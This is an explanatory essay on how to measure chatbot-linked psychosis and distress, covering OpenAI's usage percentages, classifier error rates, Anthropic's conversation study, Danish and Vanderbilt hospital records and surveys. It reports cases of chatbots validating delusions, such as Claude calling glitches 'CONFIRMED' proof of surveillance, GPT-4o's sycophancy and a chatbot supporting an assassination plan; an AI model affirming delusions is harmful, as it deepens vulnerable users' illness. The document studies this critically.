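The percentages OpenAI published in October 2025 seem to be the only ones of their kind that it has released. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new count of 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. In May, the company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not estimate how many real users have such conversations.

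The number of users has since grown by half. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. At the old rates, about 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. These estimates are weak because the models, the safeguards and the mix of users have all changed since the company took its sample.

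### Distress shown to a chatbot

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 should include someone with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about hearing voices, whether the conversation makes the illness worse, changes nothing or leads the person to ring their psychiatrist. It should also include someone whose delusion the chatbot helped to build. It should exclude a novelist drafting a character's breakdown and a mother describing her son's symptoms, though software may count them by mistake. OpenAI did not divide the total among these groups, and would need to know each person's history to do so.

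The count can also miss people whom a chatbot has harmed. The Ontario man's delusion was about a mathematical formula, so many of his messages may have looked like mathematics. A weekly count also tends to leave out the people with the worst outcomes, because users who go into hospital usually stop sending messages, and users who die are absent from every later week.

As OpenAI notes, distress exists in every society, so the 0.07% would be well above zero even if ChatGPT were harmless. Calculating how far above zero requires rates of illness in the general population.

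The company also measured how ChatGPT replied to people in distress, which is closer to measuring what the chatbot does to them. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% where users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. It did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these cuts how many bad replies remain. A 65% cut could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

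OpenAI published absolute scores for more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health. The new GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of them, and the previous version did so in 27%. Because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, it warns that these rates do not represent ordinary use.

Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so, as Platformer points out, they disagreed on as many as 29% of replies. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time. The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, but the 0.07% figure depends on judging whether a user shows signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for how often clinicians agree on that.

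### How small errors change the total

No one can read billions of messages, so companies use software to flag the ones that matter. Two numbers describe how well the software does this. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Readers of a headline usually want a third number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who are real cases. OpenAI's footnote on detection calls this "precision" and calls sensitivity "recall". The formula follows from Bayes' rule:

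positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot in a week, that one in 10,000 of them is psychotic or manic, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. All of these inputs except the number of users are invented. The software then finds 72,000 of the 80,000 real cases. It also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 799,920,000 users, which is about 400,000 people. In total it flags about 472,000 people, or 0.059% of users, and only 15% of the people it flags are real cases.

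The result is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, although the true rate in the example is only 0.01%. Small changes in specificity move it a long way:

| Specificity | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of users flagged | Share of flagged who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 72,000 | 0.009% | 100% |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 152,000 | 0.019% | 47% |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 472,000 | 0.059% | 15% |
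| 99.9% | 800,000 | 872,000 | 0.109% | 8% |

The number of people who are ill is the same in every row. A slightly broader definition of a "possible sign" could lower specificity from 99.95% to 99.9% and add 400,000 people to the total.

The calculation also works backwards, from the share flagged to the true share. The true share is the share flagged minus the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), all divided by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. If 0.07% is the raw share that OpenAI's software flagged, and its sensitivity is 90%, a specificity of 99.99% would mean about 530,000 real cases. At 99.95% there would be about 180,000, and at 99.93% there would be none. If the software instead raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, there would be 1.1 million.

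OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, for instance by having clinicians check a sample of the flagged conversations. Its announcement does not give error rates or describe any correction. The 0.07% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that many people show signs of psychosis in conversations with ChatGPT, but weak evidence about whether there are 200,000 of them or a million.

The example assumes that the software makes one decision about each user each week. If it checks every message separately, the chance of a false flag rises with the number of messages a user sends. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. A user who sends 30 messages in a week has a 0.03% chance of at least one false flag, and a user who sends 1,000 has a 1% chance. Heavy users would look more disturbed than they are because the software had more chances to make a mistake.

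### What to divide by

Each possible denominator answers a different question:

| Denominator | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | What share of everyone who ever signed up has shown signs? | Includes people who left long ago |
| Weekly users | What share of current users show signs in a given week? | Light users outnumber heavy ones |
| Conversations | How often does a conversation go wrong? | One person may have many, and a crisis may run across several |
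| Messages | How much of the traffic needs a careful reply? | People who write a lot count for more |
| Hours of use | How many cases arise for a given amount of exposure? | Long hours may be a symptom |
| Heavy users | How common are signs among those who use it most? | Illness may cause heavy use |
| Users with a prior illness | How common is a relapse among those already at risk? | Companies rarely know who they are |

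A company needs the count of messages to decide how many replies to route to a safer model. No company figure covers the last row of the table, which a psychiatrist needs when advising a patient with bipolar disorder.

OpenAI's two percentages for psychosis and mania can be combined to estimate how many flagged messages each flagged user sent. In August 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), or about 30 messages per user per week. If that ratio still held in October, 0.01% of messages divided among 0.07% of users is about four flagged messages per flagged user per week. Because OpenAI rounded both percentages, the real average could be between two and seven. Most of the 560,000 flagged users probably did not spend the week in a delusional exchange of hundreds of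 messages, though a small group could have done so even with an average this low.

Such a group would be easier to see if the company calculated a separate rate for heavy users. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that 2% of weekly users are heavy users and account for half of all those showing signs of psychosis or mania. If the overall rate were 0.07%, the rate would be 1.75% among heavy users and about 0.04% among everyone else. The company could truthfully publish the overall rate, but a family worried about a heavy user would learn almost nothing from it.

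OpenAI had reason to look at heavy users separately. In March 2025, a study it did with one of MIT Media Lab's laboratories produced troubling findings about them, according to the part of the same New York Times investigation that the Media Lab carries. Safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea was dropped until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The staff may have been right about the study, but OpenAI could have used its own data for a much larger one.

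OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters, gives the main figures. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. The second figure is more useful here, because psychiatrists worry most about teenagers who talk to a chatbot all night, and an average doesn't show how many of them there are.

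OpenAI's count of weekly users can include the same person more than once. Radar Digital, citing a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academics, explains that the company counted separate logins and, for visitors who had not logged in, browser cookies. Someone with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could count twice. If 1.2 billion users were one billion people, and each person in distress appeared only once, 0.07% of users would be 0.084% of people. This error would make distress look rarer than it is, but its effect is small compared with that of specificity.

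User counts also cover different periods. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reports an outside firm's estimate of the app's monthly users. In July 2026 OpenAI announced more than one billion "active users", but the CTV News story gives no period for that number. Dividing a weekly count of people in distress by a monthly count of users would make the problem look smaller than it is.

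### From a week to a year

Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 gives the number of people affected in a year only if nobody is counted twice. Suppose the number of users stays at 800 million and 0.07% of them, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to about 29 million, or 3.6% of users, if they are different people every week.

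The true total is the 29 million divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person appears. An average of four weeks gives 7.3 million people, and an average of ten gives 2.9 million. OpenAI could calculate this average from its logs but has not published it. Until it does, nobody can properly compare the 0.07% with published yearly rates of psychosis.

False flags make the yearly total even harder to interpret. In the invented example with 99.95% specificity, the software correctly flags 72,000 people a week and wrongly flags 400,000. Suppose each real case lasts four weeks and the false flags fall on users at random. Over a year, the software would flag about 940,000 real cases and more than 20 million other people, so the share of flagged people who are real cases would drop from 15% for a week to about 4% for the year. If the software instead wrongly flagged the same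 400,000 horror writers every week, the yearly share would rise to about 70%, though the weekly figure would be the same either way.

### What Anthropic counted in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a more detailed study with researchers at the University of Toronto. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments, or act against their own values.

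One AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' private chats.

The most common severe rating was for "reality distortion potential", at 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300, or roughly 1,140 in the sample). A severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

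A rating of "potential" distortion means that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not it did, so it would be wrong to report that Claude harms its user in one out of 1,300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues chose this measure because a transcript seldom shows what a person believes or later does.

They also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed and then acting on it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most still believed the theory at the end of the conversation. This is closer to a measure of harm than anything in OpenAI's announcement, but it is not a rate of psychosis, because false beliefs are far more common than delusions in the medical sense, and a transcript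 can't show what the user would have believed without Claude.

Sharma and colleagues think the 0.048% is probably too low, since people rarely return to a chatbot to describe the consequences. It could also be too high. Its margin of error, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for chance in sampling the conversations, but not for mistakes by the AI model that rated them.

In the researchers' comparison, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a moderate conversation that the model rates as severe still passes. If the model wrongly rated 0.05% of all conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% it rated as severe.

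Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are close by coincidence, and neither figure confirms the other. OpenAI's is a share of users and covers what those users wrote, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations and mainly covers how the chatbot replied.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. The share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health. If a million more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall without any conversation becoming safer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but this assumes that people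 use it much as they use Claude.

Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so the 1,140 severe conversations could have come from 1,140 people or from far fewer. OpenAI acknowledges the related difficulty that warning signs can be spread over several conversations that each look harmless.

A separate part of the study used conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to find such conversations would tend to miss them. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

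### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can open an account and test how a chatbot responds. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent received no alert.

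OpenAI replied that a new link can take hours to become active, so most of the tests had probably ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. OpenAI could settle the disagreement by publishing how often the accounts of real users in crisis trigger an alert, which the testers can't measure because they can't see other people's conversations.

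Outsiders can also study logs that users hand over. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, read the Ontario man's entire record and found several facts that the press had missed, according to Fortune (2025). *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian group, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals. Researchers have also analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. These collections show how conversations go wrong, but they can't show how often, because people volunteer when something has gone wrong.

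Only the companies have the denominator, and Adler argues, in a passage that Raicu quotes, that they are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu adds that OpenAI used the subtitle of its October 2025 announcement to claim success, citing a 65% to 80% reduction in inadequate replies. Mills Rodrigo goes further and blames the gap in public knowledge largely on deliberate opacity.

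A figure from the report on teenagers supports Adler's complaint. Nearly half of users paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a break reminder appearing, and OpenAI presented this as evidence that the reminders work. But nobody can tell whether the reminders had any effect without knowing how often users do the same in equally long chats with no reminder.

Companies also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI's percentages led to headlines about a million users in distress, which the company must have expected. Anthropic published examples of its own product endorsing delusions, along with signs that the problem was growing. The claim that companies publish only good news is therefore less well supported than the criticism that they decide when to publish, rarely repeat a measurement, and leave out the error rates others need to interpret it.

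The companies have reasons to limit what they publish. Anthropic cites its users' privacy. OpenAI cites immature methods. In the lawsuits against it, OpenAI also cites private information and says the first court filings often leave out facts. Privacy is a strong reason not to release conversations, and the lawsuits are a good reason not to discuss individuals. Neither is much of a reason to withhold a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, or the average number of weeks in which a flagged user reappears, since these figures reveal nothing about any individual.

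The argument that the methods are immature is better, because a series built on changing definitions could mislead people. But a company that changes its definition can apply the old and new versions to the same sample and publish both results. OpenAI already tracks other behaviour over time. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show how often people use ChatGPT and for what. Measuring distress is harder, but the company's technical capacity has grown. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes AI systems that review millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour and for their apparent effect on the user.

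Error rates alone would not show what happened to people after they closed the chat. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, hope to study chat logs and patients' clinical data together to find signs in a conversation that predict a crisis. Such a study could also show how many of the people a company would flag are ill in a psychiatrist's judgment.

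## What have hospital records and surveys found?

Hospital records contain a psychiatrist's judgment of who is ill, but rarely patients' conversations with chatbots. Two research teams, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched such records for mentions of chatbots. Others have surveyed clinicians or asked members of the public about their friends and relatives.

### The Danish records

Østergaard, who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, carried out the first search with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. The psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region provides hospital, outpatient and emergency care for about 1.4 million residents. Between September 2022 and June 2025, its staff wrote 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), the team searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT"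 and twenty misspellings, such as "ChatGBT". They found the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people most often mistype its name.

The search turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The largest group was 11 people whose delusions had worsened. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five patients with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. Others had worsening mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The evidence of harm varies within these groups. For instance, some of the six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm had asked a chatbot about self-harm, which doesn't show that the answer made them worse.

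The team also found 32 patients whose use seemed constructive. They had learned about their symptoms, looked for an informal kind of talking therapy, or sought company when lonely. Another 20 had used chatbots for practical tasks. A psychiatrist has good reason to record that a chatbot agrees with a patient's paranoid ideas, and much less reason to record that it helped the patient plan the week, so these counts don't show that chatbots harm and help psychiatric patients about equally often.

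*Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (Reiter, 2026) overstates the result. Reiter writes that chatbot use "caused harm" in 38 cases, but the researchers stress that they did not show a direct causal link, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway. Reiter also writes that the notes covered 1.5 million people, which is roughly the population of the region and almost 30 times the number of patients. But Reiter makes a good case for this kind of study, which covers a health service's ordinary patients, whereas websites that collect stories of harm depend on who has heard of the sites.

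Østergaard says "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The 11 patients with worsened delusions are a reasonable basis for advising caution, but they are not enough to estimate the size of the risk because nobody knows how many of the 53,974 patients used a chatbot.

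### The Vanderbilt records

The second search began after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to remove accidental matches, which left 73 people.

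Two raters sorted the 73 patients into three groups, and a third rater settled disagreements. In 28 patients, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Bergson and colleagues call these cases "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes. Separating the first two groups was sensible because someone can believe that an AI is controlling their thoughts without ever having talked to one, and counting such people would have doubled the number of AI psychosis cases.

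Dividing 28 by 215,712 gives 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. The numerator and denominator don't match well, because only patients with a psychotic disorder could be among the 28, while the 215,712 include everyone treated for depression, anxiety or anything else. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on a patient having a psychosis diagnosis, but they do not report how many patients had one. If 5% did, a figure invented for illustration, the 28 would be about 0.26% of patients with psychosis, 20 times the published share.

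Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the patients with neutral use and 29% of those with delusions about AI but no documented use. This finding drew the most attention. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences, which makes them especially vulnerable to a chatbot's explanations.

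That may be right, but how information gets into the notes could produce the same pattern. A patient mentions recipes during routine appointments, and people with long-standing illnesses have had years of such appointments. But a clinician meeting a newly psychotic patient has to ask what the patient has been doing for the past month. Age is a less likely explanation for the gap with the neutral group, since the median ages were 27.5 and 29. The 61% also describes who the cases were, not the risk to a person in a first episode. Calculating that risk would require the total number of first-episode patients at Vanderbilt, including those whose notes don't mention AI.

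Bergson and colleagues also point out that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. The 23 months after its release make up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. But far more people were using ChatGPT by then, which could explain the excess without any change in the risk to each user. Clinicians also named ChatGPT in their notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model well before the study ended. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

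### Which role the chatbot played

Bergson and colleagues described the 28 cases in more detail using the four roles that Torous had set out with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who brought a patient's perspective. Flathers, Roux and Torous wanted to ask what the chatbot did instead of asking "is this AI psychosis?"

| Role | Meaning in the Vanderbilt study | Patients |
|---|---|---|
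| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Torous's example of co-authoring, in the Harvard Gazette, is the case of a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin and supported his plan. Someone had to read the conversation to discover this. A hospital note that sums up weeks of chat in a sentence will seldom include enough detail to show co-authoring, so the zero in the table is weak evidence that it is rare.

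The small number of catalyst cases fits Torous's view that chatbots seldom make healthy people psychotic. However, catalyst and amplifier cases are hard to tell apart. Torous describes amplification as happening to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, whereas Bergson and colleagues required only that symptoms came before the chatbot's influence. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 were amplifier cases, so at least seven must have been both. Those patients had no earlier psychotic episode on record and would not meet Torous's description.

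For such patients, the choice of role depends on whether the first odd ideas came before or after the conversations. They may be only days apart, and the only witness may be the patient, who was becoming psychotic at the time. Ms. A's doctors had her full chat log and still could not tell which came first. The raters at Vanderbilt had only notes, and the first two disagreed about the role in roughly one case in six. Because there were only three catalyst cases, reclassifying two or three patients would roughly double that number or remove most of it.

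People having a first episode of psychosis may also have had other mental illnesses before. The records of 25 of the 28 patients showed a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before. At least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must therefore have had a history of medication, although some may have started it during that episode. Most of these patients were probably already in some difficulty when the chatbot became involved.

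### What notes leave out, and what readers add

Studies like these can find a case only if the patient mentions the chatbot, the clinician writes it down, and the note contains a search term. If, for example, half of affected patients mentioned the chatbot, clinicians recorded half of those mentions, and 80% of those notes contained a search term, the search would find one case in five. Finding 38 cases would then mean there were 190 in all.

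The real proportions are unknown, but many cases are probably lost at the first two steps. Danish psychiatrists did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 126 of the 53,974 patients in the Danish records (0.23%) had a note mentioning one for any reason. By contrast, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed new psychotherapy outpatients about chatbot use at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health.

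The German patients came later, when more people used chatbots, and their clinic mainly treats conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders. These differences can hardly explain a gap of about 130 to 1. If even 3% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 1,600 people, and most of their notes don't mention it.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, points out that some patients tell a clinician they use a chatbot but not what they discussed with it. The Danish search terms concentrated on one product and probably missed people who used others. Neither hospital could count people who became deluded but never sought treatment there.

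Østergaard concludes that the study shows "only the tip of the iceberg". This is almost certainly true of chatbot use but less certain of harm, because some of the 38 patients may not have been harmed by a chatbot. Suppose a note reads, "Up all night with ChatGPT, now sure the neighbours are spying on him." The chatbot may have strengthened the fear, or the patient may have been awake because he was already afraid. A clinician who has read about AI psychosis in the news may write the note in a way that suggests the first explanation, and a researcher looking for harm may read it that way.

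In both studies, the people who classified the notes knew what they were looking for, and neither team compared its cases with similar patients who did not use chatbots. The first two Vanderbilt raters agreed on the main groups 86% of the time, compared with about 35% if they had assigned patients at random in the same proportions. Their readings were therefore fairly consistent, but as with the Naranjo scale, consistent readings can still be wrong. Missed cases lower the totals, false attributions raise them, and nobody has measured either error.

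The same problem affects trends. Aarhus University reports a clear increase in notes about potentially harmful chatbot use, and Østergaard attributes part of it to greater awareness among staff. Wider use would also raise the number. If twice as many patients use chatbots, and clinicians become twice as likely to record potentially harmful use, the number of notes will quadruple even if the risk to each user stays the same.

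Notes that mention harmless chatbot use, such as for recipes or homework, can serve as a rough check on why notes about harm increase. If they rise as fast as notes about worsened delusions, the likely causes are wider use and greater awareness. If notes about harm rise faster, either the risk has grown or clinicians have become more alert to harm in particular. Separating those two explanations would require asking every patient the same questions each year.

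### Asking people about their friends

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a 2025 survey of his readers. He did not tell them the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to take part. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and defined "close" as family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% of the 4,156 readers who completed the survey said yes, and they reported 77 cases in all.

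To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, for a total of 150 contacts per reader and 623,400 altogether. Dividing 77 by 623,400 gives roughly 1 in 8,000. He reasoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He then tested the method on two facts with known answers. Readers' reports implied that 0.3% of their contacts had an identical twin (the true figure is 0.4%) and that 1.2% were named Michael (1.3% in the United States). These results are good evidence that 150 contacts is about right. They are weaker evidence that the count of 77 cases is accurate, because psychosis is harder to recognize than a close friend's name is to remember. People often hide psychosis, and a friend who has become obsessed with an odd theory may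 not be psychotic at all.

Mistaken answers matter more for a rare event than for a common name. If only one reader in 200 ticked "yes" carelessly or as a joke, that would account for about 21 of the roughly 70 people who said yes. Such answers would make the estimate too high, while hidden cases would make it too low.

Alexander also asked for descriptions, and 66 were clear enough to classify. Six were of people who did not seem psychotic, such as those who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. Of the other 60, 19 involved someone who already had a psychotic illness, and 19 involved someone with another risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16 cases, a person with no known risk factor had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal. In the last six (10%), a person with no known risk factor seemed fully psychotic. Alexander took a tenth of his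 first estimate to get a strict rate that counted only cases like these six, which was 1 in 100,000 people a year.

With six cases, chance could make the strict estimate too high by about two-thirds or too low by half. The estimate also depends on what friends know, and many would not know about a family history of schizophrenia. But the strict definition leaves out people with a risk factor who might have stayed well without the chatbot. They would be among the people harmed, so 1 in 100,000 is not an estimate of all the psychosis that chatbots cause. Neither is 1 in 10,000, because it includes people who were already ill or merely eccentric.

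Both rates are also shares of everyone the readers knew, including people who never used a chatbot. If half of the people they knew used one, the rates among users would be twice as high. If readers were thinking of the whole period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, rather than the last year, the yearly rates would be well under half of Alexander's estimates.

Alexander recognises that his readers are richer, better educated, more interested in AI and more drawn to controversial ideas than most people. He thinks these differences roughly cancel out, and that his readers' friends and relatives are more typical. He offered the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate when he knew of no other, and it is reasonable to use it that way. The estimate makes a rate of 1 in 100 hard to believe, but it is too rough to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 20,000.

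### Asking clinicians

In January 2026 the New York Times reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists with patients who used chatbots. Some described benefits, such as practising social skills, but most of the experiences were negative, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health). A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento, who had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies the year before, said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had grown after long conversations with AI.

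These accounts come from people trained to recognise psychosis, so they are better evidence than a friend's impression, but they don't establish a rate. Becker's doesn't report how many clinicians had seen no such patient, or how many patients the 100 had treated in total. The forensic psychiatrist's two in 30 does have a denominator, but the 30 were people facing violent felony charges, who are very different from chatbot users in general.

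Adding up the patients in such accounts would also count some people twice. One of the newspaper's cases, a healthcare professional who believed her dead brother was communicating with her, is almost certainly Ms. A. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients may be among the 28 that Bergson and colleagues found in the same hospital's records. If so, they make up a quarter of the 28, and the two sources are not independent.

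In January and February 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose "beliefs or symptoms were influenced by interactions with AI or chatbots". Of the 93 who answered, 31 said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that a third of professionals have met patients who use "AI for mental health purposes", but such use is different from influence on beliefs or symptoms. A patient can ask a chatbot for breathing exercises without any change in symptoms, while another's delusion can start with a question about physics and grow through the chatbot's replies. The society also didn't ask whether the influence was good or bad.

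A clinician who has seen one such patient in a career and a clinician who saw ten last month each count as one yes. If each of the 93 clinicians had treated 200 patients over the relevant period, and each yes stood for one patient, the rate would be 1 in 600. With 1,000 patients each, it would be 1 in 3,000. The survey didn't record how many patients each clinician had treated or how many such cases they had seen. Members of a digital psychiatry society are probably also more likely than their colleagues to ask patients about chatbots.

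The result is still compatible with Torous's remark that the expected wave of patients never reached his hospital, because a third of clinicians can each remember a case without any single clinic noticing anything unusual. About 62% of the members called the idea of AI psychosis misleading but still concerning, 20% were simply concerned, and fewer than 9% considered it overblown.

### Three percentages that look alike

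The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of the 53,974 in the records, the same percentage as OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI". Someone who sees the three figures together could easily think two hospitals have confirmed the company's estimate.

| | Danish records | OpenAI | Vanderbilt records |
|---|---|---|---|
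| Share | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.013% |
| Population | Psychiatric patients, whether or not they used a chatbot | ChatGPT users, whether or not they were patients | Mental health patients, whether or not they used a chatbot |
| Period | 34 months | One week | About 40 months |
| Event | Possible harm of several kinds from chatbot use | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened, in the raters' judgment |
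| Source | Clinicians' notes | Users' conversations | Clinicians' notes |

The Danish match disappears if one counts only the 11 of the 38 patients who had worsened delusions, since 11 out of 53,974 is 0.02%. A more suitable denominator, the number of patients who used a chatbot, would raise the share. If a tenth of the patients had used one, the 38 would be 0.7% of those users.

Another problem with the Vanderbilt comparison is that 0.013% of patients is less than a fifth of OpenAI's share of users. It is close only to the company's share of messages (0.01%), which Bergson and colleagues also quote, but there is no reason to expect a share of patients to be similar to a share of messages.

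These figures could differ even if each were measured perfectly, because OpenAI's count includes ill people whom the chatbot did not harm, whereas both hospital studies should exclude them. The figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's share is for a single week, while the hospital shares are totals for about three years. Becker's misreports OpenAI's share as monthly, but a true monthly share would probably be higher. If the Danish team followed the same patients for another year, its 0.07% would probably rise, while OpenAI's weekly estimate could stay the same.

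## How many cases would occur if chatbots did no harm?

Some of the people in the hospital records and surveys would have become ill without a chatbot. As stories spread of users who believed that ChatGPT was God, the blogger Andy Masley argued in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (June 2025) that there were no more such cases than one should expect from a product with so many users. He calls himself a critic of AI and wanted other critics to drop what he thought was a bad argument.

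### Masley's argument

Masley started from an estimate that 25% to 39% of people with schizophrenia, and 15% to 22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder, have religious delusions. About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder, so 12 to 18 million people are especially prone to such delusions. He used the higher figure, which is one in 444 of the world's 8 billion people, because other disorders can cause religious delusions too. At that rate, roughly 2.25 million of the billion or so people using chatbots every week were already prone to them.

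A headline claimed that "tens of thousands" of users believed ChatGPT was God. Masley assumed the number was 10,000, which is one in 100,000 users and about one in 225 of the prone users, and he did not find it surprising.

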